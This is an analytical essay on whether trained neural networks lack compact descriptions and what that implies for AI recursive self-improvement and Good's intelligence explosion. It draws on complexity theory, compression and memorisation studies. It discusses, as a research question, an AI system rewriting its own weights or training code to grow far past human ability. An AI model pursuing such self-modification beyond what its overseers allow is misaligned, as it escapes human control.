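# Whether learned minds are too complex to analyse, and what that means for self-improvement

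## The argument and its parts

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements to itself make it better at producing further improvements. Since the 1960s, some researchers have thought that this process could quickly take machines far beyond human ability. One objection is based on how current AI systems are made. Programmers write a fairly short program that processes a large body of data and produces a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose. If those numbers have no description much shorter than the full list, the objection goes, then nobody, including the system itself, can work out from them how to improve it. The system would have to improve by trial and error, which would be slow.

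### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

An example is a network with one input, two units that follow this rule, and an output that adds the weighted signals from the units. Its four weights are 1 and −1 from the input to the first and second units, and 1 and 0.5 from those units to the output. For an input of 3, the first unit passes on 3, the second passes on 0, and the output is 3. For an input of −2, the first unit passes on 0, the second passes on 2, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

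Now suppose the right answer for −2 is 2. Training needs a measure of error, the loss function, and the square of the miss will do: (1 − 2)² = 1. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates for each weight how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose a little, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope is −4 for the output weight of 0.5 and +2 for the input weight of −1. It is zero for the other two weights, because the first unit was silent and they had no effect on the answer. With a step size of 0.05, the output weight rises by 0.2 and the input weight falls by 0.1. Repeating the procedure gives this:

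| Round | Second unit's input weight | Second unit's output weight | Output for −2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −1.164 | 0.801 | 1.87 | 0.018 |
| 3 | −1.186 | 0.832 | 1.97 | 0.0007 |

After a few more rounds the two weights settle near −1.19 and 0.84. Nobody picked those values, and a different starting point would have led to different ones. Still, a person who looks at the four finished weights can see that the network removes minus signs. It multiplies a positive input by 1 × 1, and it reverses the sign of a negative input and multiplies its size by 1.19 × 0.84, which is almost exactly 1.

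A compact algorithm is a description of what a network computes that is much shorter than the list of its weights. "Remove the minus sign" is an algorithm for what the four weights compute, but it is barely shorter than listing them. A large language model has billions of weights, which training sets by repeating the same kind of small step over enormous amounts of text. It is much less obvious that a comparable description exists for such a model, even one as long as a book.

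Someone who saw after round 1 which algorithm the network was learning could have finished the training by setting the two weights to −1 and 1 by hand. This would be analytic improvement, which means changing a system because you understand its workings well enough to see that the change will help. The alternative is improvement by search, which here could mean nudging a weight by 0.01, measuring the loss and keeping the change if the loss falls. Gradient descent is closer to search because, although it uses the slope of the loss, it doesn't require understanding what the network is computing or why a change helps.

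### What a system could improve

A system trained in this way could improve itself by changing its weights, the training procedure that produced them, or the software and hardware around it. In the example, the weights are the four numbers. The training procedure includes the choice of two units, the squared error, the step size of 0.05 and the lesson that −2 should give 2. The network's surroundings are the computer and whatever program supplies inputs and uses outputs. A language model's surroundings include the chips, the code that runs the model on them, the tools the model can call and the instructions it receives.

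People can understand a learned system's code much better than its weights. Programmers wrote the training procedure and the surrounding software, and they can usually say what a given line is for, though they may not be able to explain why the procedure works as well as it does. Nobody wrote the weights, so there is no author who could say what any of them is for. A system that rewrites its training code therefore faces an ordinary, if difficult, programming task, while one that edits its own weights directly has to know which of several billion numbers to change, and by how much.

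### Von Neumann on the visual brain

The idea that a learned network might be its own shortest description predates trained networks of any size. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to the brain in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948 and published in 1951. He began from a theorem of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had modelled neurons as units that fire when enough excitatory inputs, and no inhibitory ones, are active. They had shown that a finite network of such units can carry out any behaviour that a person can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann thought this refuted the claim that the brain does things no mechanism could do. He still questioned whether the network would be of a practical size and whether people can put every behaviour into words.

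Von Neumann's test case was recognising that two things are alike. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise any two straight-sided triangles as triangles. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines or are indicated only by shading, and each addition makes the description longer and less precise. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of "visual analogy", the general ability to see one shape as like another. Von Neumann thought nobody could say whether defining that ability would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some altogether impractical number. He suggested that the connection pattern of the visual brain might itself be "the simplest logical expression or definition of this principle". In simple cases, stating a principle is shorter than describing the network that carries it out. But a very complicated object may be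 its own simplest description, so that any attempt to describe it in words or formal logic would produce something longer and less manageable.

Von Neumann returned to the point when the physiologist Ralph Gerard questioned him afterwards. He replied that in ten or twenty years one could probably write down everything the nervous system outwardly does, and then use the McCulloch–Pitts theorem to draw a network that does the same things. But he suspected that this network would be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. On this view, a full description of behaviour is a poor substitute for knowing how the brain is organised.

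He still believed that understanding the nervous system, and highly complicated automata in general, required a new and "essentially logical" theory, and he expected that logic would have to change towards neurology more than the reverse. He hedged the suggestion throughout, calling it "possible" and "not at all unlikely", and supported it with a passing reference to "some results in modern logic". He had no exact measure of the simplest description; Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, came later. He did not connect the suggestion with self-improvement, although the same lecture explains how one machine could build another more complicated than itself.

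McCulloch, who was in the audience, envied von Neumann his subject. He said that the designer of a computing machine has a blueprint of what it is supposed to do and how, while a psychiatrist faces "an alien, or enemy's, machine" without one. Engineers who train a neural network are somewhere in between, because they have the complete wiring diagram, including every weight, but no blueprint showing what the wiring is for.

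### The intelligence explosion and the seed AI

The objection attacks an expectation that the statistician I. J. Good put in its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

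The inference does not depend on whether the machine designs by understanding or by trial and error. Good thought that people would have to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both, to build the first such machine. He expected that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" whose behaviour his own theory of the brain would only partly explain. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would work on.

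In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He observed that human culture has grown at an accelerating rate while human brains have stayed roughly the same. In a seed AI, the improvements would feed back into the system making them.

This account depends mostly on the AI's understanding of its own code, in which Yudkowsky distinguishes four stages. At the lowest, the AI works like an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing their algorithms. Next, it can recognise that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose, and can replace one with the other. Later, it can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, to the algorithm responsible, and so can invent and test a replacement.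 At the highest stage, it can trace a continuous path from an abstract understanding of intelligence down to its own source code and stored data, and can add a new process that contributes to the whole. Its inventions need not be better than what the programmers already had. By contrast, he calls evolution the limiting case of design-and-test in which intelligence equals zero, and he asks why anyone building an intelligent machine would rely on an unintelligent method. The seed AI he pictures is largely designed, with parts that have purposes, and most of what it would need to read is code.

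*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a later paper, describes how an AI could reinvest its abilities in more computing power, faster computers and better cognitive algorithms. If the mind is a trained network, computing power and speed are external to the network, while "better cognitive algorithms" could mean either new weights or a new training procedure.

### The argument in four steps

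Set out in order, the objection runs as follows.

1. Capable minds are large learned networks.
2. What such networks learn has no compact algorithm.
3. Without a compact algorithm, analytic improvement is impossible.
4. Without analytic improvement, self-improvement is slow.

If all four hold, a capable mind improves itself slowly, and Good's explosion does not happen.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made most of this argument briefly, without mentioning description length, in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on his site, Idle Words. He said AI was succeeding because people poured huge amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks, which is close to step 1. He also said the networks are "fairly opaque after training", with no place to tweak them repeatedly to make them better "short of retraining on even more data". Similarly, he said, he cannot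 become the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived by finding the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and repeatedly operating on it, because brains are too interconnected, and artificial minds may be too. Cegłowski asserts these points more than he argues for them. Step 2 also needs a stronger claim than "opaque", since a network can be opaque to everyone who has looked at it and still have a short description that nobody has found. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have since argued for something closer to step 2.

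Step 2 says that a learned network has no compact algorithm, not even one that takes ten thousand pages of principles to state, which would still be compact for a network with a hundred billion weights. This is a stronger claim than that intelligence has no simple explanation. The introduction to Marvin Minsky's paper *Logical vs. Analogical* says that an education in science or engineering leads people to expect a "simple, compact explanation" of everything, including intelligence. One can drop that expectation without accepting step 2. Yudkowsky did so in 2002, when he called intelligence the expression of "a complex set of principles" and accused the field of envying physics, but still described an AI that improves itself by understanding those principles.

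"Slow" in step 4 can be defined on a scale that Yudkowsky takes from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. For self-improvement, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the process dies away. If it is slightly above 1, the process compounds steadily, as the world economy does, and if it is far above 1, there is an explosion. Step 4 places k below the explosive range but doesn't specify how far below.

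Steps 2 and 3 concern weights, but the conclusion covers every kind of self-improvement, including changes to the training procedure, the software and the hardware. A defender of the argument therefore has to claim either that those changes also require understanding the weights, or that they bring only slow gains without that understanding. Cegłowski's exception for retraining concerns this gap between the steps and the conclusion.

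Each step can be true or false independently of the others. Engineers might write a capable mind by hand, which would make step 1 false but leave step 2 true of every trained network. A network might have no compact algorithm as a whole but contain a faulty part simple enough to understand and repair; then step 2 would hold and step 3 would fail. Trial and error might be fast even if analysis were hopeless, provided that each trial took few resources and many could be run; then only step 4 would be wrong. Or a compact algorithm might exist that no one could find in a reasonable time, so step 2 would be false but analytic improvement would still be impractical. The argument needs all four steps, so a critic has to refute only one. But refuting one would not show that self-improvement would be fast, since a shortage of chips or data could still slow it.

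## When a network has a short description

Step 2 of the argument claims that what a large network learns has no compact algorithm. That claim depends on how short a description can be. Kolmogorov complexity, the measure that von Neumann lacked, dates from the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A file of weights is a string of bits, so every network has a Kolmogorov complexity.

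A string that repeats "01" half a million times is a million bits long, but a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because the program would have to contain the record. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because switching from one general-purpose language to another changes K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, by at most a number of bits that doesn't depend on x (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

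Anyone can show that K(x) is small by producing a short program that prints x, but showing that K(x) is large is much harder. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of mathematics has a limit L, such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. Suppose a system could correctly prove that some string has a complexity above a billion bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print the string. That program would be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove that the weights of a particular network with billions of weights have no short description. A defender of step 2 has to argue from statistics,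 or from people's failure to find a short description.

### The counting argument

The statistical argument is that there are too few short programs to go round. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than k bits, a program can have at most n − k − 1 bits. There is one program of length 0, and there are at most two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so the number of programs this short is at most

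1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n n-bit strings, or fewer than one in 2^k, can be shortened by more than k bits. With n = 10 and k = 3, for example, at most 127 of the 1,024 strings can be shortened by more than three bits, which is just under one in eight.

If someone filled a network's memory by tossing coins, the odds against the result having a description more than 100 bits shorter than the memory itself would be over 10^30 to one, since 2^k is about 1.27 × 10^30 for k = 100. A hundred bits is about twelve letters of plain text. These odds don't depend on the size of the network.

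The computer scientist Thomas Seiller applies this reasoning to algorithms in *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), which defines an algorithm as a finite graph. The graph's points are stages of the computation, and each arrow between them is labelled with an operation, such as "subtract y from x". A program implements the algorithm if one can build it by replacing each arrow with a program for the labelled operation and joining these programs together. One version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers obtains remainders by repeated subtraction, while another just has an arrow labelled "take the remainder". Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the other, but the reverse is false because a program may take remainders in some other way.

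By this definition, a neural network's sequence of matrix operations is already an algorithm. Seiller does not think this description is informative, because an algorithm should be something people can understand and communicate, so he adds a condition on size. For a function f that grows more slowly than n, meaning that f(n)/n tends to zero (written f(n) = o(n)), a program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A for which size(A) ≤ f(size(P)). If f(n) is the square root of n, a program of size one trillion needs an algorithm of size one million or less. A method that cut every program to a thousandth of its size would not meet the condition for any such f once the programs were large enough.

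Seiller's Proposition 2 is that the proportion of programs of size n that have an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. He concludes that we should not expect "generic parameter configurations" of large neural networks to have succinct algorithms.

The proposition also requires the meanings of the labels to be fixed in advance. Otherwise a graph with a single arrow labelled "run the program" would fit every program, and every large program would have a succinct algorithm. Seiller mentions a fixed procedure for turning an algorithm into a program when he connects his definition to Kolmogorov complexity. With such a procedure the counting argument works, because a short algorithm plus the procedure is a short description of the program, and few programs have short descriptions.

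### Trained networks are not random

"Generic" here means chosen at random from all programs of a given size, and nobody obtains a working network that way. Almost all strings of a trillion bits are incompressible, but a short program can print the first trillion binary digits of π. The counting argument gives the wrong answer for π because its digits weren't chosen at random. Training doesn't choose weights at random either, so step 2 depends on whether the weights it produces are among the compressible minority.

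There is some theoretical reason to think that training favours simple functions. Many training procedures use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. He proved that, for a function of high Kolmogorov complexity K, the minimum total size of the weights such a network needs to compute it is close to K / log₂ K in suitable units. A training procedure that found the smallest weights that fit the data would therefore also find something close to the simplest function that fits them. But Musat claims this connection only for the best possible solution to the training problem, which gradient descent may not find, so his theorem does not establish how simple the functions found by real training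 are.

Musat's theorem is about the function a network computes, which is also what a compact algorithm describes. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. The four-weight network that removed minus signs could have used −1 and 1 instead of −1.19 and 0.84. The weights, together with a fixed program for running them, are one description of the function, so any upper limit on the description length of the weights, plus a small constant for the program, is also an upper limit for the function. The function may have a much shorter description.

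### The training run as a description

The training procedure itself provides such a limit. Suppose that training is deterministic, so that the same code, data and random seed always lead to the same weights. Someone could then write a program that contains all three, runs the training and prints the weights. The shortest program can be no longer than this one, so

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed + c,

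where c is a small constant for the instructions that hold the parts together. The data can be in compressed form.

Training uses a great many random numbers, for example to set the starting weights, but computers normally calculate them from the seed, which is short. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a machine learning library, gets its k-th random number by encrypting k with the seed as the key. A billion starting weights that look random can therefore have a very short description. When many processors run the rest of training in parallel, the order in which they finish can affect the result, so the programmers have to fix that order or the description has to include a record of it.

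How much the limit helps depends mainly on the data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with the rules and random weights and learned by playing against itself. The chess version played 44 million games over nine hours and 700,000 training steps, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to adjust the weights. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 champion chess program, and lost none.

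*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes layers in AlphaZero's network that apply 256 filters, each covering 3 × 3 squares of the board at a time. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes the main body of the network as 19 blocks with two such layers each. One layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, so the 38 layers have about 22.4 million. At 32 bits per weight, that is 717 million bits, or about 90 megabytes.

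The training program is much smaller than the weights. According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program can implement the training algorithm. Even if the code and seed took up a megabyte (8 million bits), they would be about a ninetieth the size of the weights. This figure assumes a deterministic version of the run. The original run may have depended on the order in which thousands of chips finished their games, in which case a repeat would produce different weights. The difference may not matter much, since McGrath and colleagues compared two training runs and found that chess concepts developed very similarly in both.

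A language model is very different. Finzi and colleagues discuss one with 1.3 billion weights, which Jiang and colleagues trained on 125 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 16 bits each, the weights take up 20.8 billion bits. We can estimate the length of the data from a published formula for how well language models predict text. Under this formula, even a model of unlimited size with unlimited training data would need 1.69 nats, or 2.44 bits, to encode each token. At that rate, 125 billion tokens take up about 305 billion bits. This is a rough figure because the formula comes from a different collection of text.

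| Network | Weights as stored | Code, data and seed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 717 million bits | 8 million bits, on a generous allowance |
| Language model with 1.3 billion weights | 20.8 billion bits | about 305 billion bits |

A list of the language model's weights is about fifteen times shorter than a list of what produced them, so the limit is uninformative here. The weights may still be compressible, since they don't have to retain everything in the data. The text may also have a shorter description than any language model can find. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a program might generate natural data by simulating the physics of the world it came from, but they think no physically possible observer could run it.

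### A short description that explains little

Step 2, read literally, is false for AlphaZero. "Train a network by self-play for 700,000 steps, then use it to choose a move" is a step-by-step description of what the network computes, and written out in full it is far shorter than the weights. But a chess player will not learn from it why one move is better than another, nor will an engineer learn which weights to change to strengthen the network's endgames.

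McGrath and colleagues knew how AlphaZero had been trained but still had to investigate what it had learned. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed chess positions, then fitted simple formulas, called probes, and found that many human chess concepts could be read from that activity. Early in training, the network's evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later, although the training program contains no mention of king safety. The researchers described their results as "far from a complete understanding" and noted that probes show whether a concept correlates with the network's activity, not whether it causes the network's moves.

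Under Seiller's definition, the training run is not an algorithm for the network. A program implements an algorithm only if it carries out the algorithm's steps, and a finished network does not play millions of games against itself before each move. With the labels fixed, a network that has a succinct algorithm must have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the converse does not hold.

A defender of the argument could therefore restate step 2 as the claim that a learned network has no short description that also runs about as fast as the network. This version excludes the nine-hour training run. It also fits the argument's purpose better, since someone who wants to improve a network needs to know how it works now, and rerunning the training only produces the same weights.

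### Counting running time

In chess, a longer description of how to play can be faster to use. Finzi and colleagues note that a short program can play perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero's training program is longer and takes nine hours on about 5,000 chips. The finished network takes up tens of megabytes, and AlphaZero used it to choose moves in about 40 milliseconds each during training. The network doesn't play perfectly, but it is the only one of the three fast enough to use during a game.

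Several measures take this trade into account, including logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. Finzi and colleagues summarise the depth of a string as the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. A repeated "01" is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, since its shortest program only has to copy it out. AlphaZero's weights would be deep if every program close to the minimum length needed about as many steps as the training run. Depth would then distinguish the weights from a simple pattern, although both have short descriptions.

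Time-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a set number of steps, T. Chaitin's limit does not apply to it in the same way, because one could in principle run every shorter program for T steps and check whether any produces the string. In practice, the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so nobody could do this for anything the size of a network. A variant named after Leonid Levin sets no time limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. This penalty is too small to help the restated step 2. Running for 10^24 steps adds only 80 bits, so AlphaZero's training run would still count as a short description.

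Even a description that is short and fast to run may be impossible to find in practice. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator can be described by the generator and its seed, but without the seed, no one with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the output from coin tosses.

Finzi and colleagues designed a measure that treats such output as random. Suppose X is data drawn from some source, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data within a time limit T. Each program is |P| bits long, and specifying the actual data using its predictions takes an average of log₂(1/P(X)) additional bits. Let P* be the program that minimises the sum of these two lengths. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), and the average number of additional bits is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with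 limited time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A repeated "01" has little of either. To find data with more structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted the result perfectly, and both measures were low. Under rule 30, which may be impossible to predict without running it, the networks learned nothing, so entropy was high and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

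Any of these rules takes only eight bits to write down, one for each combination of three cells. Finzi and colleagues investigated why a network might still learn something long. They trained some networks to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, and others to work out intermediate states along the way. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and what they learned became longer as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, the networks that worked through intermediate states suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think these networks had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly, while the direct networks had learned a growing collection of shortcuts. A network's description may therefore be long because the network has to be fast, even when what it predicts follows a simple rule.

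The definition of epiplexity also makes the restated step 2 precise. P* has the smallest sum of length and leftover bits, so any other program that meets the time limit and leaves no more bits over than P* does must be at least as long as P*. If human text has high epiplexity, no short, fast program can predict it as well as P* does. A language model that predicted text that well would have no compact algorithm that ran within the time limit.

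Nobody has proved that text has high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues proved only that for some sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data, and their proof depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography. For real data they rely on estimates from trained networks. The simplest estimate involves an imagined sender and receiver who start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes each batch of training data using the network's current predictions and transmits it, and then both train their network on that batch. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained weights. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the data using the finished network's predictions, is an estimate of the bits needed to describe the weights. If a token takes 10 bits when it is sent but would take 3 bits with the finished network, the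 7-bit difference counts towards the weights. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports that Zhang and Levin have since developed an approximation to epiplexity that gradient descent can work with directly.

Finzi and colleagues turn the sender's calculation into a formula. For the language model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 125 billion tokens, the formula gives about 20 billion bits, almost exactly the space that the weights take up at 16 bits each. On this estimate, the training run does not yield a description noticeably shorter than the weights. The estimate is crude, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result is not itself a limit, and because its constants come from a different collection of text. When Finzi and colleagues compared the formula with a more rigorous method on other data, its results were typically several times too high. This model may therefore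 have a description several times shorter than its weights, and compressing real trained networks is a more direct way to find out.

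## How far trained networks can be compressed

A description a few times shorter than the weights would not refute step 2. A model with a hundred billion weights takes up 1.6 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. Ten thousand pages of text, at 2,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, take up 160 million bits, so a description of that length would be 10,000 times shorter than the weights. Engineers can compress trained networks considerably, but by far less than that. Whether anyone could ever compress them that much depends partly on why they are so large.

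### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a trained network's size may be unavoidable. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn to understand those lines. After training, researchers can inspect every weight and any part of the computation, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They think people have so far always needed a compact description to understand something usefully, so they ask which tasks have one.

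There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a Go position, and people have largely failed to distil the game into instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good Go play have a long tail, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the remaining rules would still improve the player's game a lot.

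They attribute this partly to the number of possible games of Go, which is at least 10^1600 even counting only reasonable games. That is weak evidence, because a game can be played out in a huge number of ways and still have a simple winning rule. Suppose two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of two heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With a million counters in each heap, the number of possible games is astronomical, but the second player can always win by making the heaps equal again. The long tail is better evidence, though it comes from people's failure to write down how to play Go, and nobody has proved that a short set of rules doesn't exist.

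Lillicrap and Kording's other main example is balloons. People have to learn that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that people may know megabytes of information about each. At one megabyte each, that would be about 30 gigabytes. On this view, most of the information in a working model of human abilities comes from the world, which is arguably not compressible. They also expect a system with a broad range of abilities to be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

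Go supports step 2 only if running time is counted. AlphaZero learned Go, like chess, from the rules alone, so its knowledge of the game has a short description that takes a long time to run. Facts about balloons support step 2 even if running time is ignored, because no realistic amount of computing would produce them from a short program that had no data about the world.

Many neuroscientists hope for a compact, middle-level description of the brain, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. Replacing a detailed description with a few large-scale quantities in this way is called coarse-graining. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are identical and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They accept that a simplified model might usefully predict something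 like eye movements, but they think a compact model can't do what the brain does in areas where the environment itself has no compact description.

Lillicrap and Kording leave the question open. They say that someone may yet find an "intermediate language" in which programmers could write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training it, or that someone might prove that understanding such networks is impossible. They also mention that future AI systems might understand networks that humans never can, which is the possibility that step 3 has to exclude.

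Their practical advice doesn't help the four-step argument much either. They say that a working network's weights are useful for little beyond the task it already does, and that knowing its learning rule, architecture and loss function is far more useful for making changes. If they are right, a system trying to improve itself should start with its training procedure rather than its weights.

### Matrices or the world

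Writers on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and rationality, often call trained networks "giant inscrutable matrices", and some conclude that researchers should build AI out of parts that are easier to read. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued against this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). 1a3orn thinks it is obvious that any other kind of model trained on all human text, and as good as GPT-4 at predicting it, would be no simpler, because it would have to represent everything that people write about. Matrices may even be the most readable option, since anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights, while measuring the strength of a single connection in a brain can be a major undertaking.

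So far this agrees with Lillicrap and Kording, but 1a3orn is more hopeful and holds that nothing is inscrutable in itself. The essay imagines an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of understanding Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations, from which Kepler later worked out his laws. But Kepler could replace the tables with a few laws because the planets move in a simple way, and there may be no such laws behind a table of facts about balloons.

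One commenter thought the essay contradicted itself. The commenter argued that successfully interpreting a network would turn it into an explicit program of the kind AI researchers used to try to write by hand, so it makes sense to wish they had written it that way from the start. The essay's author replied that people may be able to translate a network into a form they couldn't have found directly. For example, people can convert many networks into decision trees, which are long series of yes-or-no questions, but a method that builds decision trees from data might never find the same tree. The commenter answered that interpretation should recover the algorithm the network really uses, rather than any algorithm that gives the same outputs. For self-improvement, it hardly matters whether anyone could have written the program from scratch, because a self-improving system already has the trained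 network and only needs to translate it.

Another commenter argued that the subject matter is only partly to blame, because networks also store information in ways that are awkward whatever the subject, such as using the same units for several unrelated concepts. The author agreed that the essay had made the work sound too easy.

In August 2025, users of the forum discussed whether inscrutability was always inevitable. Programmers were never going to type in every fact, such as the usual colour of tyres, so a capable AI of any design would have had to learn an enormous amount. Some participants replied that a different learning algorithm might have stored its concepts in a known format, so that people could look up any one of them even if there were a billion. Those concepts would be just as hard to compress as a billion concepts in a network, but much easier to read. Others compared AI to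 computer security, where engineers can often prove that a program is safe if they wrote it with that in mind, but can rarely do so for an arbitrary program from the internet.

### Smaller versions of the same network

Engineers have three main ways to shrink a trained network. Pruning removes some of the weights, quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Each method produces another network, so none directly provides an explanation. They still matter for step 2, because a smaller network that does nearly the same job is a shorter description of nearly the same function.

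Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, tested quantisation on five networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They rounded the 32-bit weights to between one and eight bits without any further training. Four to six bits were enough to avoid a large loss of accuracy, which makes the list of weights about five to eight times shorter. Some language models remain useful with fewer than 2 bits per weight, according to Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*

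Bakhtiarifard and colleagues say it is standard practice to prune most of a network's weights, with only a small drop in performance. Removing nine weights out of ten would shorten the list by a factor of at most ten, and in practice by somewhat less, because the file also has to record which weights are left. If pruning and quantisation together made the model with a hundred billion weights a hundred times smaller, printing it would still take a million pages.

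Distillation has gone further on narrow tasks. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that, with one possible exception, nobody could readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, these take up 3.2 million bits, or about 200 pages, so an image classifier might have a description no longer than a novel. The 100,000 figure is not a proven minimum, and a better method might go lower. But Lillicrap and Kording say that people can't understand these compressed networks in any meaningful way, and that people struggle to find a readable form even for networks that recognise handwritten digits.

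### How much a weight can hold

Another way to find out how compressible a network is would be to fill it with information that has no shorter description and see how much fits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They chose most of each person's details at random, so we can calculate how much information a biography contains:

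| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Total | | about 47 |

The biographies also include where each person works, but the employer determines this, so a network only has to learn one location for each of the 263 employers. It has to store the other details separately for each person.

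After training on each fact about 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits of this knowledge per weight, so each person took up about 23 weights, plus a few for the name. The result was nearly the same for networks of different sizes and designs. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 1 bit per weight. They could also use what they had learned to answer questions, not just repeat sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

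They then quantised the trained models. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce the models' capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut their capacity to 0.7 bits per weight, about a third of the original. So 4 bits may be enough for an image classifier but too few for a model that stores many facts, at least with the one quantisation method they tried.

Morris and colleagues trained small language models on increasingly large collections of random token sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers then calculated how many bits each model saved when encoding the sequences. The models memorised small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the total saved levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Doubling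 the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits were useless for storage.

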